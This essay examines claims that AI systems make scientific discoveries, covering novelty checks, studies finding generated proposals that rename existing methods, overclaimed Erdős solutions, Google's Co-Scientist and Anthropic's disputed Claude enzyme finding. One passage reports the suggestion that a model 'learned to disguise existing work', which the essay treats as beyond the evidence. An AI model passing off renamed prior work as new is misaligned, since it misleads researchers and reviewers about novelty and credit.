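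Some philosophers also argue that AI systems can't be discoverers because discovery requires abilities such as understanding a subject or reflecting on one's own thinking. Duede and Friedman reject this requirement in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. They argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge, so a system without those abilities could still make a discovery. If they are right, critics have to look at what the system contributed in each case, because the nature of language models doesn't settle the question.

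That may be hard to establish. RAND predicted in June 2025 that experts would disagree for years, because the words "useful" and "novel" are vaguer than they look. It is easy to produce a correct new result by chaining together a few known facts, but hard to produce one that matters, and researchers judge what matters partly by taste and fashion. People also try out ideas on language models over many rounds, and afterwards nobody can say exactly how much of the final idea came from the model.

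The commentary correctly guessed that mathematics would be the easiest place to start, since computers can verify the proofs. It also doubted that an indisputable breakthrough would come soon, but the Riemann proof now meets that standard for correctness and importance. The commentary's point about credit has held up better, since the only account of who did what in that proof is Alpöge's own.

### Good results and earned autonomy

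A good result and an autonomous process need separate evidence. *AutoResearch AI* assesses the scientific quality of a result on five dimensions: novelty (whether the work adds something), validity (whether its conclusions follow), impact (whether it matters to other scientists), reliability (whether the system gets similar results when run again) and provenance (whether readers can trace each claim to its evidence). The survey calls the most common error "authority borrowing", which means treating strength on one dimension as proof of the others. For instance, the validity of a Lean proof doesn't show that its ideas are new.

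The survey uses other criteria for autonomy: which tasks the system actually took over, who decided what to pursue and when to stop, whether the stages form a connected loop, and who is responsible for mistakes. In the protein campaign, Claude took over the design work, but people chose the targets, ran the laboratory tests and remain responsible for what Anthropic published. The claim that Claude designed the binders without scientific guidance is therefore well supported, but it would be an overstatement to say that Claude did the research autonomously.

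Separating autonomy from quality also helps explain why the cases are hard to compare. The first AI Scientist went from idea to finished paper largely without help but produced poor work, whereas Alpöge's collaboration with Claude, which a specialist steered, produced one of the most important proofs in mathematics.

### Who gains from strong claims

Critics think companies have good reasons to blur these distinctions. *Media Monitor* reports the magazine's suggestion that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei are too busy trying to outdo each other to want a higher standard for scientific breakthroughs. Harrington wants a high standard now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI system does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism. Blurring the distinctions also hurts the companies. When people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, they can only judge the result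 a breakthrough or a flop, so useful work such as filtering candidates looks like a failure.

Strong claims also help sell products and attract attention. RAND recounts that when OpenAI released two models in April 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said they were the first that top scientists credited with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". Beel and colleagues also worry that an individual researcher could produce many seemingly new studies, at a few dollars per paper, by making small changes to existing code, and leave overworked reviewers to sort them out.

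These motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't show that it is false. Anthropic had the same commercial motive when it published the protein results, and it still reported the designs that failed. Critics also have interests, especially when they compete with an AI laboratory for credit, so their claims need checking too.

### Criticism also goes out of date

The best reply to the critics is that their evidence may describe systems that nobody uses any more. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, each on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to see how each effect changed in newer models. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

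By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight (16%) had persisted and three (6%) had grown stronger. Most had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication.

Most of the expired findings concerned things models once couldn't do, such as counting letters or finding a fact in the middle of a long document. Invented references are the most relevant example here. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations ChatGPT gave them were fake. Recent models rarely invent any, though some still do. Turner (2026), in a blog post also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best models invent none or almost none. But Beel and colleagues complained that the system cited too few papers and missed the relevant ones, which a model can still do even if it invents no references.

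The findings that have held up mostly concern models' preferences and judgement. Models acting as judges favour their own output and adjust their praise to what the user seems to like, and both effects have become stronger since researchers first reported them. This is a problem for a system in which a model rates its own idea, decides whether its own search was thorough and grades its own paper. However, an earlier preference for abstracts written by AI has disappeared, and models now lean the other way. Some weaknesses have faded but not disappeared, including false statements about specialised subjects, where most research takes place.

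In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says AI companies spend their time on models that "respond to observed problems". This may explain why publicised failures disappear first. If he is right, failures that nobody has measured could last longer.

Critics can overclaim too. Turner cites a study from April 2026 reporting that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The study tested only GPT-4o, which was almost two years old by then. He also objects to the claim that OpenScholar, a tool for searching the scientific literature, makes fewer citation errors than a leading model, because that comparison used GPT-4o too. An outdated baseline can make people look better than AI, or a new AI system look better than its rivals.

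The delay is common. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 hand-picked studies and found that the newest model each had tested was a median of 281 days old at publication, or 395 days for journal articles. Only three of the 40 had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono advises keeping the date attached to the claim. It will always be true that five of twelve experiments failed when Beel and colleagues ran the first AI Scientist on GPT-4o, but the general claim that AI systems can't run experiments reliably needs new evidence with each generation of models.

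The same rule applies to the people making the claims. Anyone who calls a newer system's work novel still has to show that the system labels known ideas correctly, even if the evidence that an older system mislabelled them is out of date. Progress in models also doesn't resolve the objection about collective discovery, because that objection never depended on models being bad at science.

Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "discovery" and may never go away. The rest is about facts that someone can check for a given system and paper. These include whether anyone had already published the method, perhaps under another name, who chose the question, who decided which runs and drafts to keep, and whether the reported results match what the code did. Another is whether the reviewers who accepted the paper checked any of this or only read the text.

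## Whether the work is new

In Beel, Kan and Baumgart's test, the first AI Scientist labelled e-fold cross-validation "novel", but the database it searched contained the papers that had introduced the method, so the method was new only to the system. A result is new to the system if the language model does not recall it and the search does not find it, new to the search index if no paper in the database contains it, and new to the field if nobody has published it anywhere. A novelty claim means that the idea is new to the field, but an empty search result shows at most that it is new to the system.

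### How a search misses the paper that matters

A keyword search looks for shared words, so it can't connect two names for the same idea unless the texts also share other words. An embedding search is better at this and could match "step size" with "learning rate". It turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the papers whose embeddings are closest to the query's. But an abstract's embedding mixes the topic, motivation and method, so a paper that used the same method on a different problem may rank below hundreds of papers that share only the query's problem.

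The system then passes a short list, often of ten papers, to the language model. If the list stops at ten and the decisive paper ranks eleventh, the model doesn't receive it. Some earlier work isn't in the index because it appeared in an old book, a thesis or a language the index doesn't cover. Other work is in the index, but the relevant part isn't in the abstract. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the paper's authors seem not to have noticed, according to Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

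Finally, the model has to judge whether anything on the list is the same idea, usually from titles and abstracts. Abstracts tend to focus on motivation and results and leave the steps of the method to the body. If a generated proposal gives an existing method a new motivation and renames its steps, its abstract may have little in common with the original paper's.

Some evaluations make novelty scores depend on the quality of a literature search. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated research ideas, bases 70% of an idea's novelty score on how little it resembles the papers that a Semantic Scholar search returns, and the other 30% on a language model's estimate. It gives the first part more weight on the grounds that it is objective. The calculation is repeatable, but an idea scores higher when the search misses the most similar existing paper. Retrieval-based positioning has the same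 flaw, since a poor search makes it easier for a method to look different from earlier work.

### Experts told to look for copying

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) recruited 13 researchers in natural language processing, mostly doctoral students and recent graduates, and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the sources. The experts assessed 50 documents: 10 showcase papers from the first AI Scientist, 4 example proposals from an idea generator that Chenglei Si and colleagues had built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 36 new proposals from the same generator. The new proposals covered 12 topics that matched the experts' specialities.

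The experts scored each proposal from 1 to 5 for similarity to earlier work. A 1 meant that the proposal was completely novel, a 2 that it very slightly resembled existing papers, and a 3 that it was fairly similar to existing methods but did not match any small set of papers. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method mixed two or three earlier works, and a 5 that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism.

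Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source paper's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) kept a score of 4 or 5 after this check, including seven with a 5. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors for another six, and including these raises the share to 36%. The experts judged only two documents completely original.

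Source authors replied to emails about 18 documents, and six of those ended up with a score of 2 or 3, so a third of the accusations that could be checked did not hold up. If the six unchecked accusations held up at the same rate, the overall share would be 32%.

Source authors confirmed heavy borrowing in five of the 14 showcase documents and seven of the 36 new proposals. The samples are too small to conclude that showcase papers are worse, but the problem evidently occurs in developers' own examples too.

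One of the five was a proposal from Si and colleagues called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. Gupta and Pruthi matched each part of its method to a part of a 2023 paper, "Generating with Confidence". The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly the items in a set are connected. The earlier paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs.

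The generator checked its proposals for copying by sending up to ten rounds of queries to Semantic Scholar, narrowing the results to the ten most similar papers, and having Claude compare each one with the proposal. This check discarded only about 1% of proposals, and every document that got a 5 had passed a check of this type. Gupta and Pruthi also tried two other tools on the confirmed cases. Turnitin, a commercial text-matching detector, found none of the sources. OpenScholar, the literature search tool, suggested four or five related papers for each document and included the source in one case.

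Gupta and Pruthi tested where checks for copied research fail by having GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, after Claude refused to do it. When given a proposal and its source side by side, Claude and GPT-4o each recognised about 89% of the copies. When they first had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, Claude caught 51.3% and GPT-4o 68.5%. Turnitin and OpenScholar, tested on only 36 of the proposals, caught none. The models were much better at recognising a copy when given its source than at finding the source themselves. These were easy cases, because each proposal copied a single paper. The test set contained only copies, so it doesn't measure how often the same checks would reject a new idea.

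Gupta and Pruthi think that 24% is probably an underestimate, because a thorough search takes more time than the experts had. They concede that telling experts to presume plagiarism may have raised scores. They also suggest that the model may have "learned to disguise existing work", which goes beyond their evidence. They showed that the methods matched, but a model could produce a match by imperfectly recalling a paper, without any aim to hide it. The documents came from 2024 models, so the figure may not apply to current systems.

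### Experts told to rate novelty

The study that produced the idea generator had reached a much more favourable result. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write and review ideas. They compared 49 ideas from human experts, 49 from the generator, and 49 generated ideas that a human expert had chosen. They put all the ideas into the same format and style so that the prose wouldn't reveal the source, and 79 reviewers rated them blind.

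The reviewers judged the generated ideas significantly more novel than the human ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which breaks the study down step by step, gives average novelty scores of 5.64 and 4.84 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 10. The generated ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The different instructions can explain why experts in the same field reached such different conclusions. Si and colleagues' reviewers rated how novel each idea seemed, which depends on what a reviewer knows and remembers. A phrase like "resonance graph" sounds new to someone who isn't looking for its ordinary equivalent. Gupta and Pruthi's experts assumed from the start that a source existed, so an odd name prompted them to ask what the thing was usually called. An expert in the second study noticed where the semantic resonance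 proposal came from, which reviewers in the first had missed.

Reviewers told to assume good faith will miss copies, while those told to presume plagiarism may find it in an ordinary resemblance, as the source authors' corrections suggest. The two results are also compatible, since generated ideas can score higher for novelty on average even if a quarter of them have a close precedent. But Gupta and Pruthi didn't have their experts look for the sources of human proposals, so their study can't show whether people borrow less. An experiment that gave human and generated proposals to both kinds of reviewer would settle much of this.

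Rating ideas one at a time can also hide a lack of variety. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) points out that a single idea may look novel even when the full set of ideas from the same source is narrow. Gupta and Pruthi found a sign of this when they compared generated and human titles on the same topics. The embeddings of the generated titles were on average only 76% as spread out, even though the generator had already removed near-duplicates.

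Si's group then tested how the ideas would look after someone had carried them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, either human or generated, and reviewers scored the finished projects blind. Scores for the generated ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure that the two rounds shared. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives the changes:

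| Measure | Generated ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, the generated ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. After execution they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although this difference was not statistically significant.

The fall in effectiveness is easy to understand, since reviewers of a proposal have to guess how well it will work. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change what other people have already published. Perhaps vague wording had made the idea look more original than it was, and the finished project showed exactly what the method does. Or perhaps disappointing results lowered reviewers' opinion of everything else. The lead in novelty that made the first study famous didn't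 last. But scoring a finished project is a different task from searching for its source, so reviewers could have missed a renamed method in both rounds.

### Erdős problems with published answers

People also mistake "no match found" for "new". In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Manchester mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects many of the thousands of questions Erdős posed, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". OpenAI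 staff who had spread the claim apologised, and the post disappeared.

Bloom's list records the solutions that one careful curator knows of, and Weil had treated problems with no solution listed there as unsolved. The literature search was still good work, as Bloom said at the time. Mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved. The following month, OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately described the achievement as "locating previously published solutions to 10 problems".

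In December 2025, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open, and reported what happened to every answer. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one.

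For five of the remaining 13 problems, Aletheia had found a published solution. For three more, it had worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. The last five solutions seemed new, though three of them solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues thought none of the five was worth a research paper by itself.

The team once counted nine new solutions but cut the number to five after searching further and consulting outside experts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) now lists four new solutions and nine known ones, which suggests that one more has changed category. The team describes its classification as "at best, an upper bound on novelty". Finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it answered the intended question took longer than any other step, including checking the proofs.

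Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces something it absorbed in training without crediting the source. They read Aletheia's logs for the three rediscovered solutions and saw no sign that it had copied them from a paper. But the logs don't record what the model learned in training. One of the three problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's mathematical olympiad team, and olympiad questions are often used to train models.

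AI solutions are now routinely reclassified when someone finds comparable earlier work. The mathematician Terence Tao set up a wiki to track AI work on Erdős problems, and it has a category for these cases. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts about 25 entries in that category and around 80 in the one for literature searches.

### Erdős problems that AI did solve

Some of the solutions since then are clearly new, and Bloom is among those who have acknowledged this. In Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), *FrontierMath Erdős*, he writes that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, and calls their solution by AI "a watershed moment". All three had been the subject of many papers and partial results.

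An overlooked solution is unlikely for problems that so many specialists read about, but nobody had searched as hard for answers to the obscure ones. The unit distance result also used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), related techniques solved other important problems within days, which would be unlikely if the result were a reworded old method.

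OpenAI solved three more Erdős problems in August, as part of its ten advances in mathematics and computer science. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that researchers raised the possibility that key ideas in the ten results came from their own unpublished work. A search of published papers can't settle whether they did.

Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a significant idea from a repackaged one. To measure ability more fairly, they chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and gave each of five models one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. This is a low rate, but every solution is new to the literature as far as Bloom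 knows, and readers can see how many attempts failed.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an agent resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems". Adamczewski and Bloom re-examined this count and found that the nine were formal statements drawn from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four.

### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

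The usual difficulty with testing novelty is that the answer may already be in the literature. A 2025 test of Google's Co-Scientist, a group of Gemini agents that propose and rank hypotheses, avoided this problem by using a question whose answer a laboratory had found but not yet published.

Researchers at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. cf-PICIs travel inside particles like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to Imperial's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the team discovered in 2023 that cf-PICIs build the head of such a particle but not the tail needed to infect a cell. The team did not yet know how the same cf-PICIs got into very different species. Their later experiments showed that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages,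 and that the type of tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

Before this was public, the researchers asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across species. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, write that the system "independently proposed" this. Another version of the article calls the hypothesis "groundbreaking" and says it was produced "with only minimal background information".

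Co-Scientist received helpful background. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system was given the research question, the introduction to the study and its list of references. According to *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, the material included the team's own 2023 paper, which already described cf-PICIs stealing phage tails. At that time the researchers believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell, but they later learned that it can also pick up loose tails outside cells. The article suggests that Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it overlooked the same-cell limit that had held the researchers back.

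José Penadés, one of the Imperial researchers, said, "Everything was already published, but in different bits." He added that other AI systems had failed to put the bits together, some even when his team gave them the paper containing the answer. Combining published facts into a correct conclusion that nobody has published is a real contribution, and many human papers do the same. The case therefore supports a claim that Co-Scientist produced a hypothesis that was new to the literature, but not that it made the discovery before the laboratory did. In the *Nature* article, Gottweis and colleagues say only that it "recapitulated" the finding. The test also used a single question, chosen by people who knew the answer and which references led to it.

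### How accurate the automatic checks are

Most automated systems can't check their ideas against a laboratory's unpublished results, so they rely on a language model to judge novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared such judgements with those of experts on 1,381 research ideas. The models' reasons were much like the experts', but the verdicts differed significantly. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a novelty score is right.

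Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested eight novelty checks, seven from existing systems and one of their own, ClaimNov. To get ideas they knew were old, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each of 95 recent papers as four disguised proposals, ranging from a change of voice to a full restructuring that started from a different theory. Each check received a disguised proposal and a list of up to 20 papers, once with the original on the list and once without it. A good check should reject the proposal when the original is listed and accept it otherwise.

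To get new ideas, they generated proposals from papers presented at NeurIPS 2025. They kept 400 that contained at least one contribution which, according to a language model, was missing from the earlier papers but appeared in research published after March 2026. A check that rejected one of these proposals would have discarded an idea that other researchers later published.

| Check | Disguised papers caught | Rejected with the original off the list | Later-published ideas rejected |
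|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| Si and colleagues' generator | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

The perfect score for Si and colleagues' check is uninformative because the check rejected nearly everything. ScholarEval accepted everything, though Liu and colleagues had to set its pass mark themselves. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did well at both accepting new proposals and rejecting unoriginal ones. ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with the claims of earlier papers, so it doesn't reject a whole proposal because one part is old. ClaimNov's developers ran this test, and its lead over CoI-Agent was not statistically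 significant once they allowed for the similarity between related proposals.

Two of these checks had produced very different results in earlier use. In 2024, the first AI Scientist's check passed nearly every idea that Claude proposed, and Si and colleagues' check discarded about 1%. Liu and colleagues changed the model to Sonnet 4.6 and the search to a short list of closely related papers. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular combination of prompt, model and search, and a developer who changes any of them needs to measure accuracy again.

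The short lists also make the results look better than they would in practice. Someone has already done the hardest part by narrowing the literature to 20 papers that include the original. Gupta and Pruthi's figures of 51.3% and 68.5% are a better guide to how models perform when they must find the original themselves, although newer models may search better.

Even with a short list, the checks often failed to identify the right paper when only one contribution was old. Liu and colleagues collected 160 cases in which a reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, had named an earlier paper that already established part of a submission. No check ranked that paper first in more than 47% of cases, and ClaimNov did so in only 21%. Reviewers therefore can't rely on these tools to find the earlier work behind part of a generated paper.

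### What share of "novel" papers are new

Even a fairly accurate check can label a lot of old work "novel". Suppose a system produces 1,000 papers, of which 600 are new to the field and 400 are not. Its check misses 40% of the old ones, a rate about midway between those of the two models in Gupta and Pruthi's Semantic Scholar test, and wrongly rejects 10% of the new ones. The check then marks 540 new papers (90% of 600) and 160 old ones (40% of 400) as novel, so about 23% of the 700 papers marked "novel" are old.

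In general, if *p* is the share of papers that are new, *m* the share of known papers that the check misses, and *f* the share of new papers that it wrongly rejects, then:

share of "novel" papers that are new = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*m*]

The share of "novel" labels that are right depends heavily on how many of the papers are new to begin with. If only 200 of the 1,000 papers were new, the same check would label 180 new papers and 320 known ones as novel, and just 36% of those labels would be right. With ClaimNov's error rates from the short-list test, about 88% would be right. Wrongly rejecting new papers also lowers the share. In the first example, a check that rejected half of the new papers would label 300 new papers and the same 160 known ones as novel, and the share would drop from 77% to 65%.

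Nobody has measured the true starting share for a current system. Gupta and Pruthi's results give a rough upper limit for older systems, because the documents they studied came from systems that already screened for novelty. Source authors confirmed heavy borrowing in 24% of the documents, so at most 76% were new by that standard. This figure is close to 77% by coincidence, since the 60% in the example was an assumption.

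The calculation also assumes that the check runs once on each idea. Some systems, including CoI-Agent, generate another idea after a rejection. If the new idea is the same known idea in different words, it gets another chance to pass. With a 40% miss rate and independent attempts, a known idea has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Developers who report that an idea passed a novelty check should also report how many earlier versions failed it.

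## Whether the system did the work itself

A developer who shows that a result is new still has to show who produced it. People can make some of the decisions in a research project while a system makes the rest, so "autonomous" means little unless it is clear which decisions the system made. Eight decisions come up in most projects: choosing the question, supplying the code or data, setting the measure of success, filtering the candidates, running the tests, interpreting the results, writing the paper and selecting what to publish.

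### How much each decision matters

People can settle much of a research project before the system starts work. Those who gave the first AI Scientist a code template had chosen the dataset and the baseline before the model generated any ideas. The person who poses a question can also supply part of the answer. Someone who asks whether a particular enzyme has an undiscovered partner has already guessed what kind of thing to look for, whereas asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is true gives the solver no help.

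Readers can easily overlook who chose the measure of success. In Anthropic's protein campaign, people decided that a design would count as successful if it bound to its target. Claude then worked for up to 48 hours without scientific guidance, but it had that criterion throughout.

Selection at the end can matter just as much. Suppose a system writes 20 papers with no help, and a researcher reads them all, finds that only one is good and submits it. The system wrote that paper autonomously, but it can't autonomously produce good papers, because without the researcher it would have released all 20 without identifying the good one.

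One way to judge how much a human decision reduces a system's credit is to ask whether someone else would have made the same decision. Anthropic's staff approved access requests during the protein campaign, but almost any colleague would have approved the same ones, so the approvals barely reduce Claude's credit. Levent Alpöge's guidance in the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts for much more, because few people would have known which direction to take.

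A system that runs overnight with nobody touching it is autonomous for that night. Saying that it "autonomously discovered" something makes a claim about a longer period, from when someone chooses the question to when someone realises that the answer is worth announcing. Biologists criticised Anthropic's enzyme finding of September 2026 for presenting an unexplained pattern as a discovery. The finding is a good case for separating an autonomous run from an autonomous discovery, because the company published an unusual amount about who did what.

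### The wording of the announcement

The title of Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery. In the introduction, Anthropic writes that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", and a little later that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system. It also describes the new kind of biology it hopes to establish, in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". This project may not have met that aim, but if it did, Claude did not discover the system autonomously.

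Anthropic also wrote that its scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote more cautiously that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude" and called it a "Claude-led discovery", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

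Journalists differed in how they divided the credit. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, told readers of Smithsonian magazine that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own". The Society of Environmental Journalists listed another outlet's story, *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026). That headline credits the AI with the discovery, but the summary presents the AI as a tool, saying that "Biologists at Anthropic" "had used artificial intelligence to identify genes".

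### How the agents found the repeats

Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, drawing on the technical report Anthropic released with the announcement. The scientists gave Claude one research brief, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to defend themselves against viruses.

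The agents ran on a model called Claude Mythos 5. One agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed the work. Agents could also open new tasks, so the search could go in directions that nobody had specified. The search lasted 21.5 hours and took 949 agent sessions, which the company rounded to 21 hours and 950 agents in its announcement.

The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases. They then scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote up the most promising candidates for people to read. Constantin reports 19 write-ups, based on the technical report, while Recul reports 20, based on the announcement.

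An agent made the finding during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye" and called the DNA "spectacular". Before writing this up, the agent counted the repeats, compared them with systems that biologists had already described, and looked for earlier papers.

The best evidence for Claude's independence is how it found the repeats. The brief, as Constantin describes it, asked for enzyme systems and did not mention repeats. Claude noticed something odd next to an enzyme, decided it was worth investigating, and checked whether anyone had already described it. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that this is a real shift, because an agent took a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data.

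People cut the search from 1.9 billion clusters to about 200,000, a factor of about 9,500, by asking for reverse transcriptases in the brief. Claude then cut those to about 20 reports, a factor of about 10,000. By this rough measure, naming the type of enzyme narrowed the search almost as much as everything Claude did afterwards.

That comparison overstates the people's contribution. Biologists have long known how to recognise a reverse transcriptase from its sequence, but the agents did the recognising, and nobody had a rule for predicting which of the 200,000 would be interesting. Even so, choosing a type of enzyme that bacteria often use against viruses gave the agents a much better place to look than the whole database.

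### What people did before and after the search

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's technical report divides the work into two phases. In the first, the agents searched "without human intervention" until they delivered their reports to human reviewers. In the second, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

Unless Anthropic meant its sentence about limited involvement to cover only the first phase, the announcement leaves out that the scientists directed the analysis, which is different from writing an initial prompt or doing laboratory work. The technical report is the better guide because it identifies who was in charge of each phase. "Autonomous" fairly describes the 21.5 hours but not the analysis that followed.

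Human scientists also did all the laboratory work. Amodei said that Claude may one day run the equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today".

Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". The author list shows that Anthropic had experts available, but not how much they guided the system. They probably mattered most at the start of the search, when someone wrote the brief, and at the end, when someone read some 20 reports and had to decide which to pursue. A reader with less training might have passed over an unexplained row of repeats.

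The scientists' expertise could also have reached the agents earlier, through training. Anthropic writes that a single team works on "everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments in the lab". "Only high-level direction" presumably refers to what the scientists told Claude about this search, not to whatever they had taught it about biology beforehand. Such training doesn't disqualify Claude from credit, any more than good teaching disqualifies a student.

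### What the system does

Anthropic named its find ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in the DNA of bacterial viruses (phages) and has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, which is an enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters of DNA long. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but claims that Claude appears to have been the first to notice the array and the partner gene.

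ART's layout resembles CRISPR, where the array stores short guide sequences that direct an enzyme to specific stretches of DNA. But ART has none of the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby. According to Constantin, Anthropic says that only a few known systems share ART's set of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study ART, but it isn't evidence that ART does any of those things.

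In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs accounted for up to 8% of all phage RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something useless, so the array probably has a function.

Nobody knows what that job is. The team describes the system's function for the phage as "currently unknown" in its report, and has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on the short RNAs. Amodei referred to the system's "biotechnological utility (if any)". Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, read the report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota stressed that the results are preliminary and don't demonstrate gene editing or a mechanism.

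On 11 October, Anthropic posted the work to bioRxiv, where biologists share papers before peer review. Interpretation therefore remains the most open of the eight decisions, and neither Claude nor the scientists can yet take credit for it.

### The same finding in someone's drafts

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and the team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". It had not published its findings. "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," he said in a New York Times story republished by The Irish Times and summarised by Bot Mutiny. He told CNN that "it is essentially the same finding", not a case of two groups studying similar proteins.

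The dispute is about more than priority because Mestre used Claude extensively during his doctorate, and his private account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. His team also used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. He told the Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

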